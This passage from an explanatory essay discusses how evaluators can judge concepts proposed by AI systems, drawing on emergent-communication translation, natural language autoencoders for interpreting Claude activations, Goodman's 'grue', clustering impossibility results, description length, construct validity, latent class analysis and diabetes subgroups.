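More sentences reduce only the second term. The first term falls when things have more relations to each other, so a richer language is easier to translate. Halving the agreement *α* makes the first term four times as large. Goldwasser and colleagues confirmed these patterns only on small artificial languages. Still, the formula suggests that a concept is easier for an evaluator to translate when it appears in many different statements, and that a shared background matters more than a large number of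 messages.

The theory is less helpful for a concept that English lacks. Goldwasser and colleagues say that if whales discuss something that only an animal with sonar would have words for, the mermaid might just write "(something about echolocation)", which is a correct translation by their definition. An evaluator could therefore have a perfect translator and still learn almost nothing about the new concept.

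### Translating messages between artificial agents

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried unsupervised translation on codes that AI agents had developed for themselves. One agent saw a photograph and sent a message of six symbols, chosen from a set of 64. The other used the message to find the photograph among ten. The agents started without a shared code. After training, the second agent chose correctly 70% to 80% of the time.

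The researchers trained a translator on the messages and on a separate collection of English captions. The training data didn't show which captions belonged with which messages. They then compared the translations with captions people had written for the same photographs. They used several measures, including BLEU, which counts matching sequences of words and runs from 0 to 100.

The translations scored between 6.1 and 9.2, depending on how similar the ten photographs were. These scores are low, but the same method scored only 5.7 on real Chinese captions and 0.07 on messages from untrained agents. The untrained agents are an important comparison because a translator trained on thousands of captions might produce a believable one from meaningless symbols. A separate measure of how well a text fits a photograph gave 0.15 for the untrained agents, up to 0.19 for the translations and 0.29 for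 human captions. On this measure, the best translations closed less than a third of the gap between the untrained agents and human captions.

The translator invented some of the English. One translation described the objects in a photograph and then added "and a mouse", though no mouse was visible. Levy and colleagues think the translator had learned how long a caption usually is and added words to reach that length. The sentence is coherent, so an evaluator without the photograph would have no reason to doubt the mouse.

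The agents used the most varied messages when they had to tell apart similar things, such as a giraffe and a cow, and these messages were the hardest to translate. The theory that richer languages are easier to translate is about how many relations connect the things being discussed. Levy and colleagues measured the variety of the symbols instead, so their result doesn't necessarily contradict the theory.

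### Why translating there and back can mislead

A popular way to check a translation is to translate it back and compare the result with the original. Suppose a translator confuses left with right in both directions. "Turn left" in French becomes "Turn right" in English, and then "Turn left" in French again. The final French matches the original, even though the English would send a driver the wrong way.

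The same thing can happen with any reversible mistake. Let *T* be a correct translation into English, *B* a correct translation back, and *s* any reversible way of scrambling the English. A faulty translator applies *s* after *T*. If the return translator first undoes the scrambling, the original text *x* comes back exactly:

*B*(*s*⁻¹(*s*(*T*(*x*)))) = *B*(*T*(*x*)) = *x*.

The comparison shows that the English preserved the information in the original, but not that an English speaker would understand it correctly. A good translation can also fail this check if the return translator is bad.

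The problem is greater when the two translators are trained together, because they can develop a private code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses such a pair to interpret what happens inside Anthropic's Claude models. One model turns an activation, the list of numbers inside Claude at a given point in a text, into an English description. The other reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction, and the pair recovers about 60% to 80% of the variation in the numbers.

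The researchers acknowledge that the models could meet this goal with English that is unreadable or even unrelated to what the numbers represent. They keep it readable by first training the models on summaries of ordinary text and then penalizing changes from that style. The descriptions still contain false details. For example, when a passage mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king who isn't in the passage. The researchers found the general themes more reliable than the details, and trusted a claim more if it appeared in the descriptions for several neighbouring points in the text.

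*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that an accurate reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the right activation, which a false description can also do. In Grandy's example, a party guest successfully picks out a man by calling him "the man with a martini", although the man is drinking water. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that training on reconstruction made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also led them to include more unsupported details.

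An evaluator can make the check harder to cheat by having the English translated back by a person or model that had no part in producing it. Errors are then less likely to cancel out, although two models trained on similar text may still make the same mistake.

Another test is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when Claude was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", then used the reconstructing model to work out how the activation should change. When they made that change inside Claude, it switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

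This is stronger evidence than an accurate reconstruction, because Claude's behavior might not have changed. But it doesn't settle every question about meaning. In a similar experiment, the researchers changed a description so that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded, and Claude's choices changed too. They concluded that the description had revealed a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the description might equally have revealed a record of the instructions or a tendency to give certain answers, since the same intervention would have changed Claude's choices either way.

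## Telling a useful concept from an arbitrary one

An evaluator may understand a concept perfectly and still have no reason to keep it. "Sevener", for a person whose surname has seven letters, is easy to translate and apply but useless for nearly every purpose. Collecting more data isn't enough to separate useful concepts from arbitrary ones, because any set of cases fits an enormous number of concepts equally well, and something besides the data has to rule most of them out.

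### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example of an arbitrary concept in 1955. An object is grue if someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2030, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one of them is also grue. The same observations therefore fit both "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue", but an emerald that a miner digs up in 2031 will be green if the first statement is true and blue if the second is.

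Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to reject it. Goodman made this point with a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", which they would call "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen".

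Accidents in how data is collected can produce arbitrary concepts. Suppose a hospital replaces its blood analyser in March, and the new machine gives platelet counts 10% higher than the old one. A clustering program might then put two patients with identical blood in different groups because one was tested in February and the other in April.

Goodman's solution was entrenchment, a word's record of use in earlier predictions. People have predicted things with "green" far more often than with "grue", so when the two lead to conflicting predictions and the evidence is equal, we should trust the prediction made with "green". Words for the same things share a record, so French predictions made with *vert* also count for "green". If an unnamed variable in a model picks out a familiar category, that category's whole record counts for the variable too.

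Goodman's theory doesn't automatically reject a new concept for having no record of use in past predictions. It rejects a prediction only if it conflicts with one that uses better entrenched words. A new concept can also inherit some entrenchment from a broader one. For example, a group of undiagnosed patients who all lack the same enzyme falls under "enzyme deficiencies", a category that has supported many good predictions, unlike "colours that depend on when someone looks".

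Even so, entrenchment is a weak guide to new concepts because it mostly reflects habit. Doctors relied on the four humours for centuries, and the category "fish" had long included whales when zoologists removed them. Goodman also measured entrenchment by how often people had used a word to make predictions, whether or not those predictions were right. By that measure, a language model could entrench its own word overnight by using it in a million predictions. An evaluator should give credit only for predictions that could have failed but proved correct.

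### The ugly duckling theorem

Another way to judge a concept is by whether it groups things that are alike, which requires a way to measure likeness. In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved that simply counting the groupings two things share can't measure it. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proved a general theorem that covers both this result and "grue".

The proof is easy to follow with two swans and a duckling. Each bird can be in a grouping or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible groupings.

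| Grouping | Includes both swans | Includes swan A and the duckling | Includes swan B and the duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No birds | No | No | No |
| Swan A | No | No | No |
| Swan B | No | No | No |
| Duckling | No | No | No |
| Swan A, swan B | Yes | No | No |
| Swan A, duckling | No | Yes | No |
| Swan B, duckling | No | No | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Number shared** | **2** | **2** | **2** |

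Every pair shares exactly two groupings, so by this count a swan is as similar to the duckling as it is to the other swan. The same is true of any number of things. There are 2ⁿ possible groupings of *n* things, and any pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of them, because each of the other *n* − 2 things can be in or out. For example, any two of ten things share 256 groupings.

*Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022) points out that the conclusion that everything is equally similar is absurd, so at least one assumption behind it must be false. The easiest to give up is that every grouping corresponds to a property that matters for similarity. Realists count only the properties they regard as natural, and pragmatists count those relevant to their purpose, so both have to choose the properties before they start counting.

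People decide which features a clustering program compares when they select the columns in its data. If a hospital records each temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the program puts all columns on the same scale, temperature counts twice. Patients with fevers will then look more alike than they otherwise would, and the program may report a new group only because of the redundant column. An evaluator should ask who chose the features and whether another sensible choice would have produced the same group.

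### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Even when everyone agrees how far apart the cases are, a program still has to turn the distances into groups. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method of doing this can meet three conditions that all sound reasonable. Suppose a program uses the distances between villages to divide them into groups:

- **Scale invariance:** the groups stay the same if every distance is multiplied by the same number, as when someone switches from miles to kilometres.
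- **Richness:** every possible way of dividing the villages is the result for some set of distances.
- **Consistency:** the groups stay the same if villages in the same group move closer together and villages in different groups move further apart.

The three conditions conflict. Suppose a method meets all of them. Richness means that there is a map on which the method leaves every village on its own, and another on which it puts all the villages in one group. If we enlarge the one-group map until its shortest distance is longer than the longest distance on the other map, scale invariance means that the method still puts all the villages in one group. But we could also get this enlarged map by increasing every distance on the map of separate villages. Consistency means that the method must then leave every village on its own, which is a contradiction.

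A method can meet any two of the conditions. For example, a program might start with each village in its own group and repeatedly join the two nearest groups. The condition it breaks depends on the rule for when it stops.

| When the program stops | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| When five groups remain | Richness |
| When the next gap is more than 10 km | Scale invariance |
| When the next gap is more than half the longest distance on the map | Consistency |

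These rules can produce different groups from the same map, and nothing on the map shows which rule is right.

In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David blame the result mostly on how Kleinberg set up the problem. Suppose a program finds six groups of villages, which form three pairs of neighbours. If the three pairs move far apart from each other, the six groups are as good as before, but a division into three now looks better. Kleinberg's consistency condition doesn't allow the program to switch. Ackerman and Ben-David propose scoring each division instead, and require only that such a change never worsen the old division's score, so a different division may still come to score better.

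With this change, the three conditions are compatible. One score that meets them uses a central village for each group. For each other village, it divides the distance to the nearest centre by the distance to the second nearest, and then averages these ratios. A village 2 km from one centre and 10 km from the next gets 0.2, and a village halfway between two centres gets 1, so a lower average is better.

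This makes it possible to compare divisions without contradiction, but it doesn't show which score to use. Ackerman and Ben-David describe several scores that meet their conditions. One uses the largest gap between neighbours in a group, so it can favour keeping a long string of villages beside a river together, while the score based on centres might favour splitting it. They also had to add a fourth condition to exclude scores that, for instance, penalize any division that separates two particular villages. They acknowledge that their conditions can't be complete in the usual sense, because clustering has no agreed definition to check them against.

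In *Clustering*, von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) argue that nobody can judge a clustering method without knowing what someone wants the groups for. A bus company may want a string of villages along a river as one group because a single route can serve them, while an ambulance service may want compact groups around each station. The paper recommends classifying clustering problems by their uses instead of looking for one method that is best for everything.

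This is good advice, but people often don't follow it. *Clustering* (2018), a later note by Ben-David, says that practitioners choose algorithms without realizing what the choice implies, even though different algorithms often give drastically different results. When an AI system presents an unfamiliar group, the evaluator should find out which method produced it and whether anyone chose that method for a reason.

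A more recent result makes the situation look less arbitrary. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, studied methods that return groups within groups, such as villages within districts within counties. Versions of Kleinberg's conditions are compatible here, because new subgroups can appear without the larger group disappearing. Infinitely many methods meet the conditions, though several popular ones, including average linkage and Ward's method, don't. Some of the qualifying methods contradict each other, but any finite collection of them will agree on groups that are far enough apart. An evaluator can therefore put more trust in a group with a wide gap around it than in one whose edge runs through many similar cases, although the gap still depends on the features that somebody chose.

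### Making a concept pay for its definition

Compression is a possible cure for arbitrary concepts. According to the minimum description length principle, the best account of some observations is the one with the shortest total description, counting both the account itself and whatever it leaves unexplained. In symbols, it minimizes

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*O* | *M*),

where *L*(*M*) is the length of the model and *L*(*O* | *M*) is the length of the observations once we have the model. This penalizes "sevener", because its definition takes up space and shortens almost nothing else.

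A cookbook uses the same idea when it explains once how to make a white sauce and then just says "white sauce" in each recipe. Suppose the explanation takes 150 bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a good compression program needs roughly one bit for each letter of English, so this is a sentence of about 25 words. If using the term saves 30 bits per recipe, the gain over *n* recipes is 30*n* − 150 bits:

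- With 12 recipes, the book gains 360 − 150 = 210 bits.
- With four recipes, it loses 150 − 120 = 30 bits.

The term breaks even at five recipes. Whether it is worth having depends on the whole collection, so an evaluator can't judge it from one impressive use.

Cao and Yang turn this into the first of two conditions for a new concept. Let *L*(*f*) be the length of the shortest solution to task *f* that a system can find with a limited amount of searching, and *L*′(*f*) the length of the shortest one it can find after adding the concept. If the system can't find a solution, the length is infinite. A concept π, which takes *L*(π) bits to define, repays its cost across a family of tasks if

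*L*(π) + Σ *L*′(*f*) < Σ *L*(*f*),

where each sum covers every task in the family. Their other condition is that the concept should bring some tasks within reach, meaning that the system couldn't solve them before with the same amount of searching but now can.

A concept can make a task feasible by shortening its solution, because each bit removed halves the number of possibilities. A program that tries a million candidates a second takes about 36 years to try every 50-bit solution. If a concept shortens the solution by 30 bits, the program can try every 20-bit candidate in about one second.

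If a task was previously impossible, its old length is infinite, which makes the right-hand side of the formula infinite. The concept then passes the first condition however long its definition is, provided that the system can now solve every task in the family. If any task remains unsolved, the left-hand side is infinite too, and the concept fails. It is more informative to add up the savings on tasks that were solvable both before and after, and to report the newly solved ones separately.

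A fair calculation also includes tasks that don't use the concept. In a language with 16 equally common instructions, each one takes 4 bits to specify. Adding the concept as a 17th instruction raises this to about 4.09 bits, so a program of 50 instructions that never uses it gets about 4 bits longer. This increase is small for one good concept, but it adds up if a system keeps hundreds of bad ones.

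### The choice of starting language

Compression favours "green" over "grue" only if we start with "green" and "blue", because "grue" then needs a longer definition. In a language that starts with "grue" and "bleen", "green" needs the longer definition. Measuring length therefore risks relying on entrenchment again, by favouring concepts that already have names.

The usual answer is the invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. It applies to any two programming languages, *U* and *V*, that can each express every possible computation. Let *K* be the length of the shortest program that produces some data *x*. Then

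*K*ᵤ(*x*) ≤ *K*ᵥ(*x*) + *c*,

where *c* doesn't depend on *x*. This is because anyone with a program in *V* can put a translator in front of it and run the result in *U*. The constant *c* is the length of the translator. The same argument works in the other direction with a different translator, so the choice of language can change the shortest length by only a fixed amount, however much data there is.

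This is a good answer when there is a lot of data and one concept saves more on each case than its rival. With little data, the result can depend on the constant. A translator may take a few hundred bits for a very small language and many thousands for an everyday one. If the two translators take 1,000 bits together, the cookbook's gain of 210 bits proves little, because a different starting language might turn it into a loss. At 30 bits per recipe, ruling this out would take 39 recipes, compared with six to show a gain in the original language.

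The theorem doesn't settle the case of "grue". Until 2030, "green" and "grue" describe every examined emerald equally well, so examining a million more before then would save the same number of bits with either word. Only the lengths of their definitions differ, and those depend on the choice of language. More data helps only when two concepts differ on some of the observed cases.

The theorem is about the shortest program that exists, whether or not anyone can find it, but a system can search only a limited number of programs. If a solution is 20 bits longer in another language, the system may have to search a million times as many candidates, so a task that is feasible in one language may be infeasible in the other. Cao and Yang's condition about new tasks is therefore particularly sensitive to the starting language.

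An evaluator can reduce the problem by choosing a language before seeing the proposal and then repeating the calculation in a second language. If possible, the proposer's designers should not have created either language for the task. This matters because many of the apparent discoveries made by AM, a 1970s program, came from its notation. Cao and Yang conclude from AM's history that an observer's impression of novelty isn't enough and that someone has to remove the new concept and see whether performance gets worse.

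### Programs that build their own libraries

Library-learning programs apply the compression test automatically. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021, saves a recurring fragment of its solutions as a new function only if doing so shortens the library and the solutions combined. It also trains a neural network to predict which functions a new task will need, then tries its tasks again with the larger library.

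In one set of tasks on lists of numbers, DreamCoder made a function that finds the largest number, used it to make another that finds the nth largest, and used that to sort a list. The sorting program is short when written with these functions, but so long without them that trying every program up to that length would take many times the age of the universe. The functions therefore meet both of Cao and Yang's conditions, at least in DreamCoder's starting language.

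Stitch, a program from 2023, extracts reusable functions from large collections of existing programs much faster than DreamCoder does. It is very good at finding functions that shorten those programs. But a function that shortens existing programs won't necessarily help with new problems, so an evaluator has to test separately whether it does.

A language model system can build up a library of saved results that look like useful new concepts but don't help it solve later problems. In 2025, Ian Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined LEGO-Prover, a system that proves theorems and saves lemmas (small intermediate results) for later proofs. They found no evidence that later proofs directly reused the saved lemmas. The system's advantage over simply prompting the same language model also disappeared once they accounted for the amount of computation used.

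Two simple measurements would reveal this in other systems: how often later solutions use each saved concept, and how well the system performs without it, given the same amount of computation. Cao and Yang recommend keeping a concept in a system's long-term memory only while it remains useful. A concept's record in a library is evidence of its usefulness only on the tasks that people gave the system, so the evaluator has to judge whether those tasks resemble the ones that matter.

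### Signs of an arbitrary concept

A concept is more likely to be arbitrary if its boundaries move when the method changes slightly. An evaluator can test this by repeating a clustering of patients with a different measure of similarity, without one of the columns, or without a random tenth of the patients. If 46 of a group's 50 members stay together every time, the evaluator can describe the group and note the four uncertain cases, but if only 19 do, there may be no real group.

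A stable boundary can still be arbitrary. A program that divides adults into two groups at the average height will put the boundary in nearly the same place every time, even though there is no gap in heights there. The evaluator should check whether the cases on either side of a stable boundary also differ in ways that the program didn't use to draw it.

A concept is also suspect if it helps only with the data used to find it. An AI system can try thousands of groupings and report the best one. If each useless grouping has a 1% chance of appearing to predict which patients will return to hospital, about ten of 1,024 will appear to. Compression partly corrects for this, because specifying one of 1,024 candidates takes 10 bits, which the evaluator can add to the concept's description length. But the evaluator needs to know how many candidates the system tried. Testing the concept on cases that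 were not used in the search is a more direct check, and testing it on a sample from another hospital is better still.

People can also protect an arbitrary concept by adding exceptions after it fails. Suppose a proposer calls food "stranded" when nobody will use it because something that goes with it is missing, and claims that stranded food is especially likely to be thrown away. If the diaries of a new group of families don't support this claim, the proposer might exclude condiments, then December, then families with dogs. Each exception makes the definition longer. If the concept started with a gain of 210 bits and each exception adds 40 bits more than it saves, the sixth turns the gain into a loss of 30 bits.

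Some changes made to a concept after it fails are justified. When Uranus didn't follow its predicted orbit, astronomers suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to its calculated position. They later tried to explain Mercury's orbit with another unknown planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. Both suggestions fitted the orbits that had prompted them, but only Neptune was there when astronomers looked. An evaluator who receives a revised concept should therefore ask what else the revision predicts and check that first.

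## Validating a category with several imperfect measures

To check what else a concept predicts, an evaluator usually has to measure something, and without a reference standard every available measure is imperfect. Psychologists studying anxiety, doctors diagnosing diseases that no test detects perfectly, and physicists measuring temperature have all had this problem, and they made progress by checking several flawed measures against each other.

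### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses "construct" for a supposed attribute, such as anxiety, that people can't observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which measurements support the claim that such an attribute exists and that they measure it. It becomes important when no measure is good enough to serve as the standard for the others.

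In their imaginary example, students' scores on a questionnaire, test X, correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Someone who wants only to predict sweating needs only this number. But if a psychologist claims that test X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition instead.

More measurements help to decide whether Test X measures anxiety or ambition. Test X also correlates with ratings of tenseness by members of the student's fraternity (0.45), with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking (0.55), and with an existing anxiety questionnaire (0.68). It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, though a test of ambition would probably correlate with both. Each result has other possible explanations, but anxiety, unlike ambition, explains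 the whole pattern.

Cronbach and Meehl call the full set of predicted relations a nomological network. It relates observable things to each other, constructs to observable things, and constructs to other constructs. In the family diaries, food is "stranded" when nobody will use it because something that goes with it is missing. An evaluator might predict that families who buy more sausages will finish the hot-dog buns, and that the price of the buns will make little difference.

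If a prediction fails, something in the network is wrong, but the failure doesn't show what. When two anxiety tests disagree, the fault may be in either test or in the idea that anxiety is a single thing. People also have to agree on the network before they can agree on the evidence. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open attacks and another includes repressed hostility, the same results may convince only one of them. The proposer of a new category, or an evaluator acting for it, therefore has to write down the predictions.

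A network can connect surprisingly different things. Psychologists built one scale of a personality test from the answers of hospital patients diagnosed with "psychopathic personality". Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and nurses whose supervisors called them unafraid of mental patients. According to Cronbach and Meehl, anyone who knew the scale could have guessed these results. Such guesses are good evidence if people make them in advance, as experts did when asked about the hunters. Guesses made afterwards are much weaker evidence, because a vague idea of a psychopath can fit almost any group.

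Imperfect measures can also put bounds on how much of a test's variation comes from the construct. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. At least 16% of the variation in the creativity scores then has nothing to do with creativity, so creativity accounts for at most 84%. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, creativity probably accounts for at least 36%. The true share could be lower, because the test and the puzzle may also have something irrelevant in common.

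Few psychologists do this kind of work. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that most researchers use the term "construct validity" without measuring the network, so nobody knows how valid many popular tests are.

### Convergent and discriminant checks

A bathroom scale that always shows 3 kg too much is reliable, because its readings are consistent, but they are wrong. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible. Validity requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible. The difference is one of degree, since methods can be more or less independent.

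They recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods. Different measures of the same trait should agree (convergent evidence), and measures of different traits should not agree strongly (discriminant evidence). A proposed category can fail because its measures agree too well with those of an old category, since it may then be the old category under a new name.

The table shows part of a 1934 study that they reanalysed. Schoolchildren rated their classmates' honesty and school drive, and the same classmates took a word-association test meant to measure both traits. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

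| | Honesty, classmates | School drive, classmates | Honesty, word test | School drive, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, classmates | (0.80) | | | |
| School drive, classmates | 0.78 | (0.89) | | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.12 | 0.08 | (0.38) | |
| School drive, word test | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 | (0.36) |

Campbell and Fiske check such a table in four steps:

1. **Two measures of the same trait should clearly agree.** Here the correlations are only 0.12 for honesty and 0.16 for school drive.
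2. **They should agree more than measures that differ in both trait and method.** School drive narrowly passes. Honesty fails, because classmates' ratings of honesty agree slightly better with the word test's score for school drive (0.15).
3. **They should also agree more than measures of different traits by the same method.** Both traits fail badly. Children who thought a classmate was honest usually thought the classmate was hard-working too (0.78).
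4. **The traits should be related in the same way whichever methods people use.** This step needs at least three traits, because two traits have only one relation between them.

The classmates' ratings probably reflect how much the children liked each other at least as much as they reflect honesty. A psychologist with only those ratings would have seen reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.89 and might have thought the ratings excellent.

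Social intelligence was a new category that failed these checks. A test from the 1930s measured it with several subtests, including memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of other people's mental states. These three correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. The sense-of-humour subtest correlated at 0.48 with an ordinary comprehension test, so it had more in common with general mental ability than with the rest of social intelligence. In another study, people who spoke well of their fathers in an interview tended to speak well of their bosses too (0.64). The correlations were only 0.19 and 0.08 when the researchers measured one attitude by interview and the other by checklist, so the interview result may not reflect a general attitude to authority.

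Asking a language model to sort the same patients twice measures its reliability. Asking a second model trained on much of the same text is only a slightly stronger check, and agreement among human raters has similar limits if they all went to the same medical school. A better check would compare the model's groups with the results of a different kind of measurement, such as a tissue test.

### Two tests, two populations and six equations

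Doctors often have to evaluate a new diagnostic test by comparing it with an older one that also makes mistakes. If they treat the older test as perfect, they will blame the new one for some of the older one's errors. Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a test used no well-defined gold standard, the medical term for a reference standard.

Latent class analysis avoids this by treating the illness as an unobserved category and working out how common it is, and how often each test is wrong, from the pattern of results. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to do it with two tests and two populations. A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. The method depends on these conditions:

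- the illness is more common in one population than in the other
- each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations
- among ill people, and separately among healthy people, an error on one test doesn't make an error on the other more likely.

Suppose test A has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, test B has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.95, and the illness affects half of the first population and a tenth of the second. Both tests are positive for some ill people and, by coincidence, for a few healthy ones:

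- First population: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 28.25%
- Second population: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 6.05%

The evaluator knows none of the numbers on the left and sees only the results:

| Result | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 28.25% | 6.05% |
| Only test A positive | 16.75% | 10.95% |
| Only test B positive | 9.25% | 5.45% |
| Both tests negative | 45.75% | 77.55% |

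Each column adds up to 100%, so it contains three independent facts, and the two columns give six equations. There are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences (the share of each population that is ill).

To solve them, let *p* and *q* be the prevalences in the first and second populations. Test A is positive for 45% of the first population and 17% of the second, a gap of 0.28. Test B is positive for 37.5% and 11.5%, a gap of 0.26. If the two tests had nothing to do with each other, both would be positive for 0.45 × 0.375 = 16.875% of the first population. The real figure is higher by 0.11375, because ill people tend to test positive on both. In the second population the excess is 0.04095. Dividing each excess by the product of the two gaps, 0.0728, cancels out the error rates and leaves only the prevalences:

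*p*(1 − *p*) / (*p* − *q*)² = 1.5625

*q*(1 − *q*) / (*p* − *q*)² = 0.5625

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (1 − *p* − *q*) / (*p* − *q*) = 1, so *p* = 0.5. The first equation then gives (*p* − *q*)² = 0.16, so *q* is either 0.1 or 0.9. With *q* = 0.1, the share of people who test positive in each population gives the original sensitivities and specificities.

The other answer, *q* = 0.9, describes the same two groups with the labels "ill" and "healthy" swapped. The equations can't determine which group is ill, so Hui and Walter choose between the answers using prior knowledge, for example that a test in regular use is better than guessing.

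Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the prevalence was 2.7% in the first population and 71.7% in the second, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. This agreement is encouraging, but the culture results came from the same earlier study as the sanatorium data and can't be used to check the estimates for healthy people. The method also requires the tests' errors to be independent, which is doubtful here. Hui and Walter consider that condition reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of these were skin tests on the arm.

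### What the equations can't show

The method can't show that the illness exists, because it starts by assuming that everyone belongs to one of two groups. With as many unknowns as equations, it can usually find two groups that fit the data exactly. Suppose we use two tests for whether someone is "large", one based on whether their shoes are above a certain size and the other on whether their gloves are, and collect results from two countries. The equations may well give a precise figure for the prevalence of large people in each country, even though no boundary separates them from everyone else.

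A third population makes a partial check possible because it adds three equations but only one unknown, its own prevalence. That leaves two equations to spare. In the example above, suppose test A is positive for 31% of the third population. The prevalence there must then be 30%, so test B should be positive for 24.5% of people and both tests for 17.15%. If either observed figure is clearly different, the populations may contain a third kind of person, or one of the tests may work differently in one population.

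But the spare equations don't detect errors that the tests share. Suppose a common medicine can make both tests falsely positive. Each test still gives a false alarm for the same share of healthy people as before, but 3% of healthy people now get false alarms from both, instead of 0.5%. Both tests are then positive for 29.5% of the first population and 8.3% of the second. An evaluator who still assumes independent errors gets these answers:

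| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of test A | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity of test B | 70% | 70% |
| Specificity of test A | 90% | 93.8% |
| Specificity of test B | 95% | 98.6% |
| Prevalence, first population | 50% | 52.6% |
| Prevalence, second population | 10% | 14.7% |

The calculation counts many of the tests' shared false alarms as illness, so both tests look better than they are, and the illness seems almost 50% more common in the second population than it is. Results from a third population in which 30% of people are ill would fit these wrong estimates perfectly, because every population is a mixture of the same two kinds of people, ill and healthy, and any such mixture can also be described as a mixture of the two slightly wrong groups in the estimate.

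Adding a third test that works differently is more useful. Three tests in two populations give 14 equations for eight unknowns, and the six extra equations can reveal an error that only two of the tests share. An error common to all three may still go unnoticed, which is a serious possibility if the tests are three language models that learned from the same web pages.

### Five kinds of diabetes

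Doctors have traditionally divided diabetes into type 1, in which the immune system attacks the cells that make insulin, and type 2, which covers most other patients. *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes* (Ahlqvist, Storm and colleagues, 2018) used clustering programs to look for a finer division among 8,980 newly diagnosed adults in southern Sweden.

The researchers chose six measurements: age at diagnosis, body mass index (BMI), HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months), an antibody typical of type 1 diabetes, and estimates of how much insulin the patient produces and how strongly the body resists it. One program, which could determine the number of groups automatically, found five in both men and women. A second program sorted the patients without the antibody into four groups and gave similar results.

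| Subgroup | Main features | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Severe autoimmune | Antibody present, too little insulin | 6.4% |
| Severe insulin-deficient | No antibody, too little insulin, high blood sugar | 17.5% |
| Severe insulin-resistant | High BMI, strong resistance to insulin | 15.3% |
| Mild obesity-related | High BMI without strong resistance | 21.6% |
| Mild age-related | Older at diagnosis, milder disease | 39.1% |

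The subgroups stayed much the same when the researchers resampled the patients 2,000 times. Similar subgroups appeared in three other groups of 1,466, 844 and 3,485 patients from Sweden and Finland.

The subgroups also differed on measures that the programs had not used to form them. Allowing for age and sex, insulin-resistant patients were about 3.3 times as likely as those with mild age-related diabetes to develop moderately severe kidney disease over roughly four years. In another group of patients, followed for 11 years, the insulin-resistant ones were almost five times as likely to suffer kidney failure. Early eye damage was most common in the insulin-deficient subgroup. A gene variant already linked to type 2 diabetes was more common than usual in three of the four subgroups without the antibody, but not in the insulin-resistant one.

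This is the kind of network that Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and few categories proposed by AI systems have comparable support. Ahlqvist and colleagues were careful not to claim that the subgroups had different causes or were the best possible division. They also hadn't tested whether the subgroups predicted anything better than the measurements used to define them did.

Dennis, Shields and colleagues made that comparison in *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes* (2019), using data from two large drug trials. The first, ADOPT, randomly assigned 4,351 newly diagnosed patients to one of three drugs for up to five years. The second, RECORD, followed 4,447 people who had had diabetes for about seven years on average. The researchers found similar subgroups in both trials and compared them with simple measures that any diabetes clinic has.

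| What they predicted | Subgroups | Simple measures |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening blood sugar (variation explained) | 8% | 9%, from age at diagnosis |
| Kidney disease (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.58 | 0.90, from kidney function at the start |
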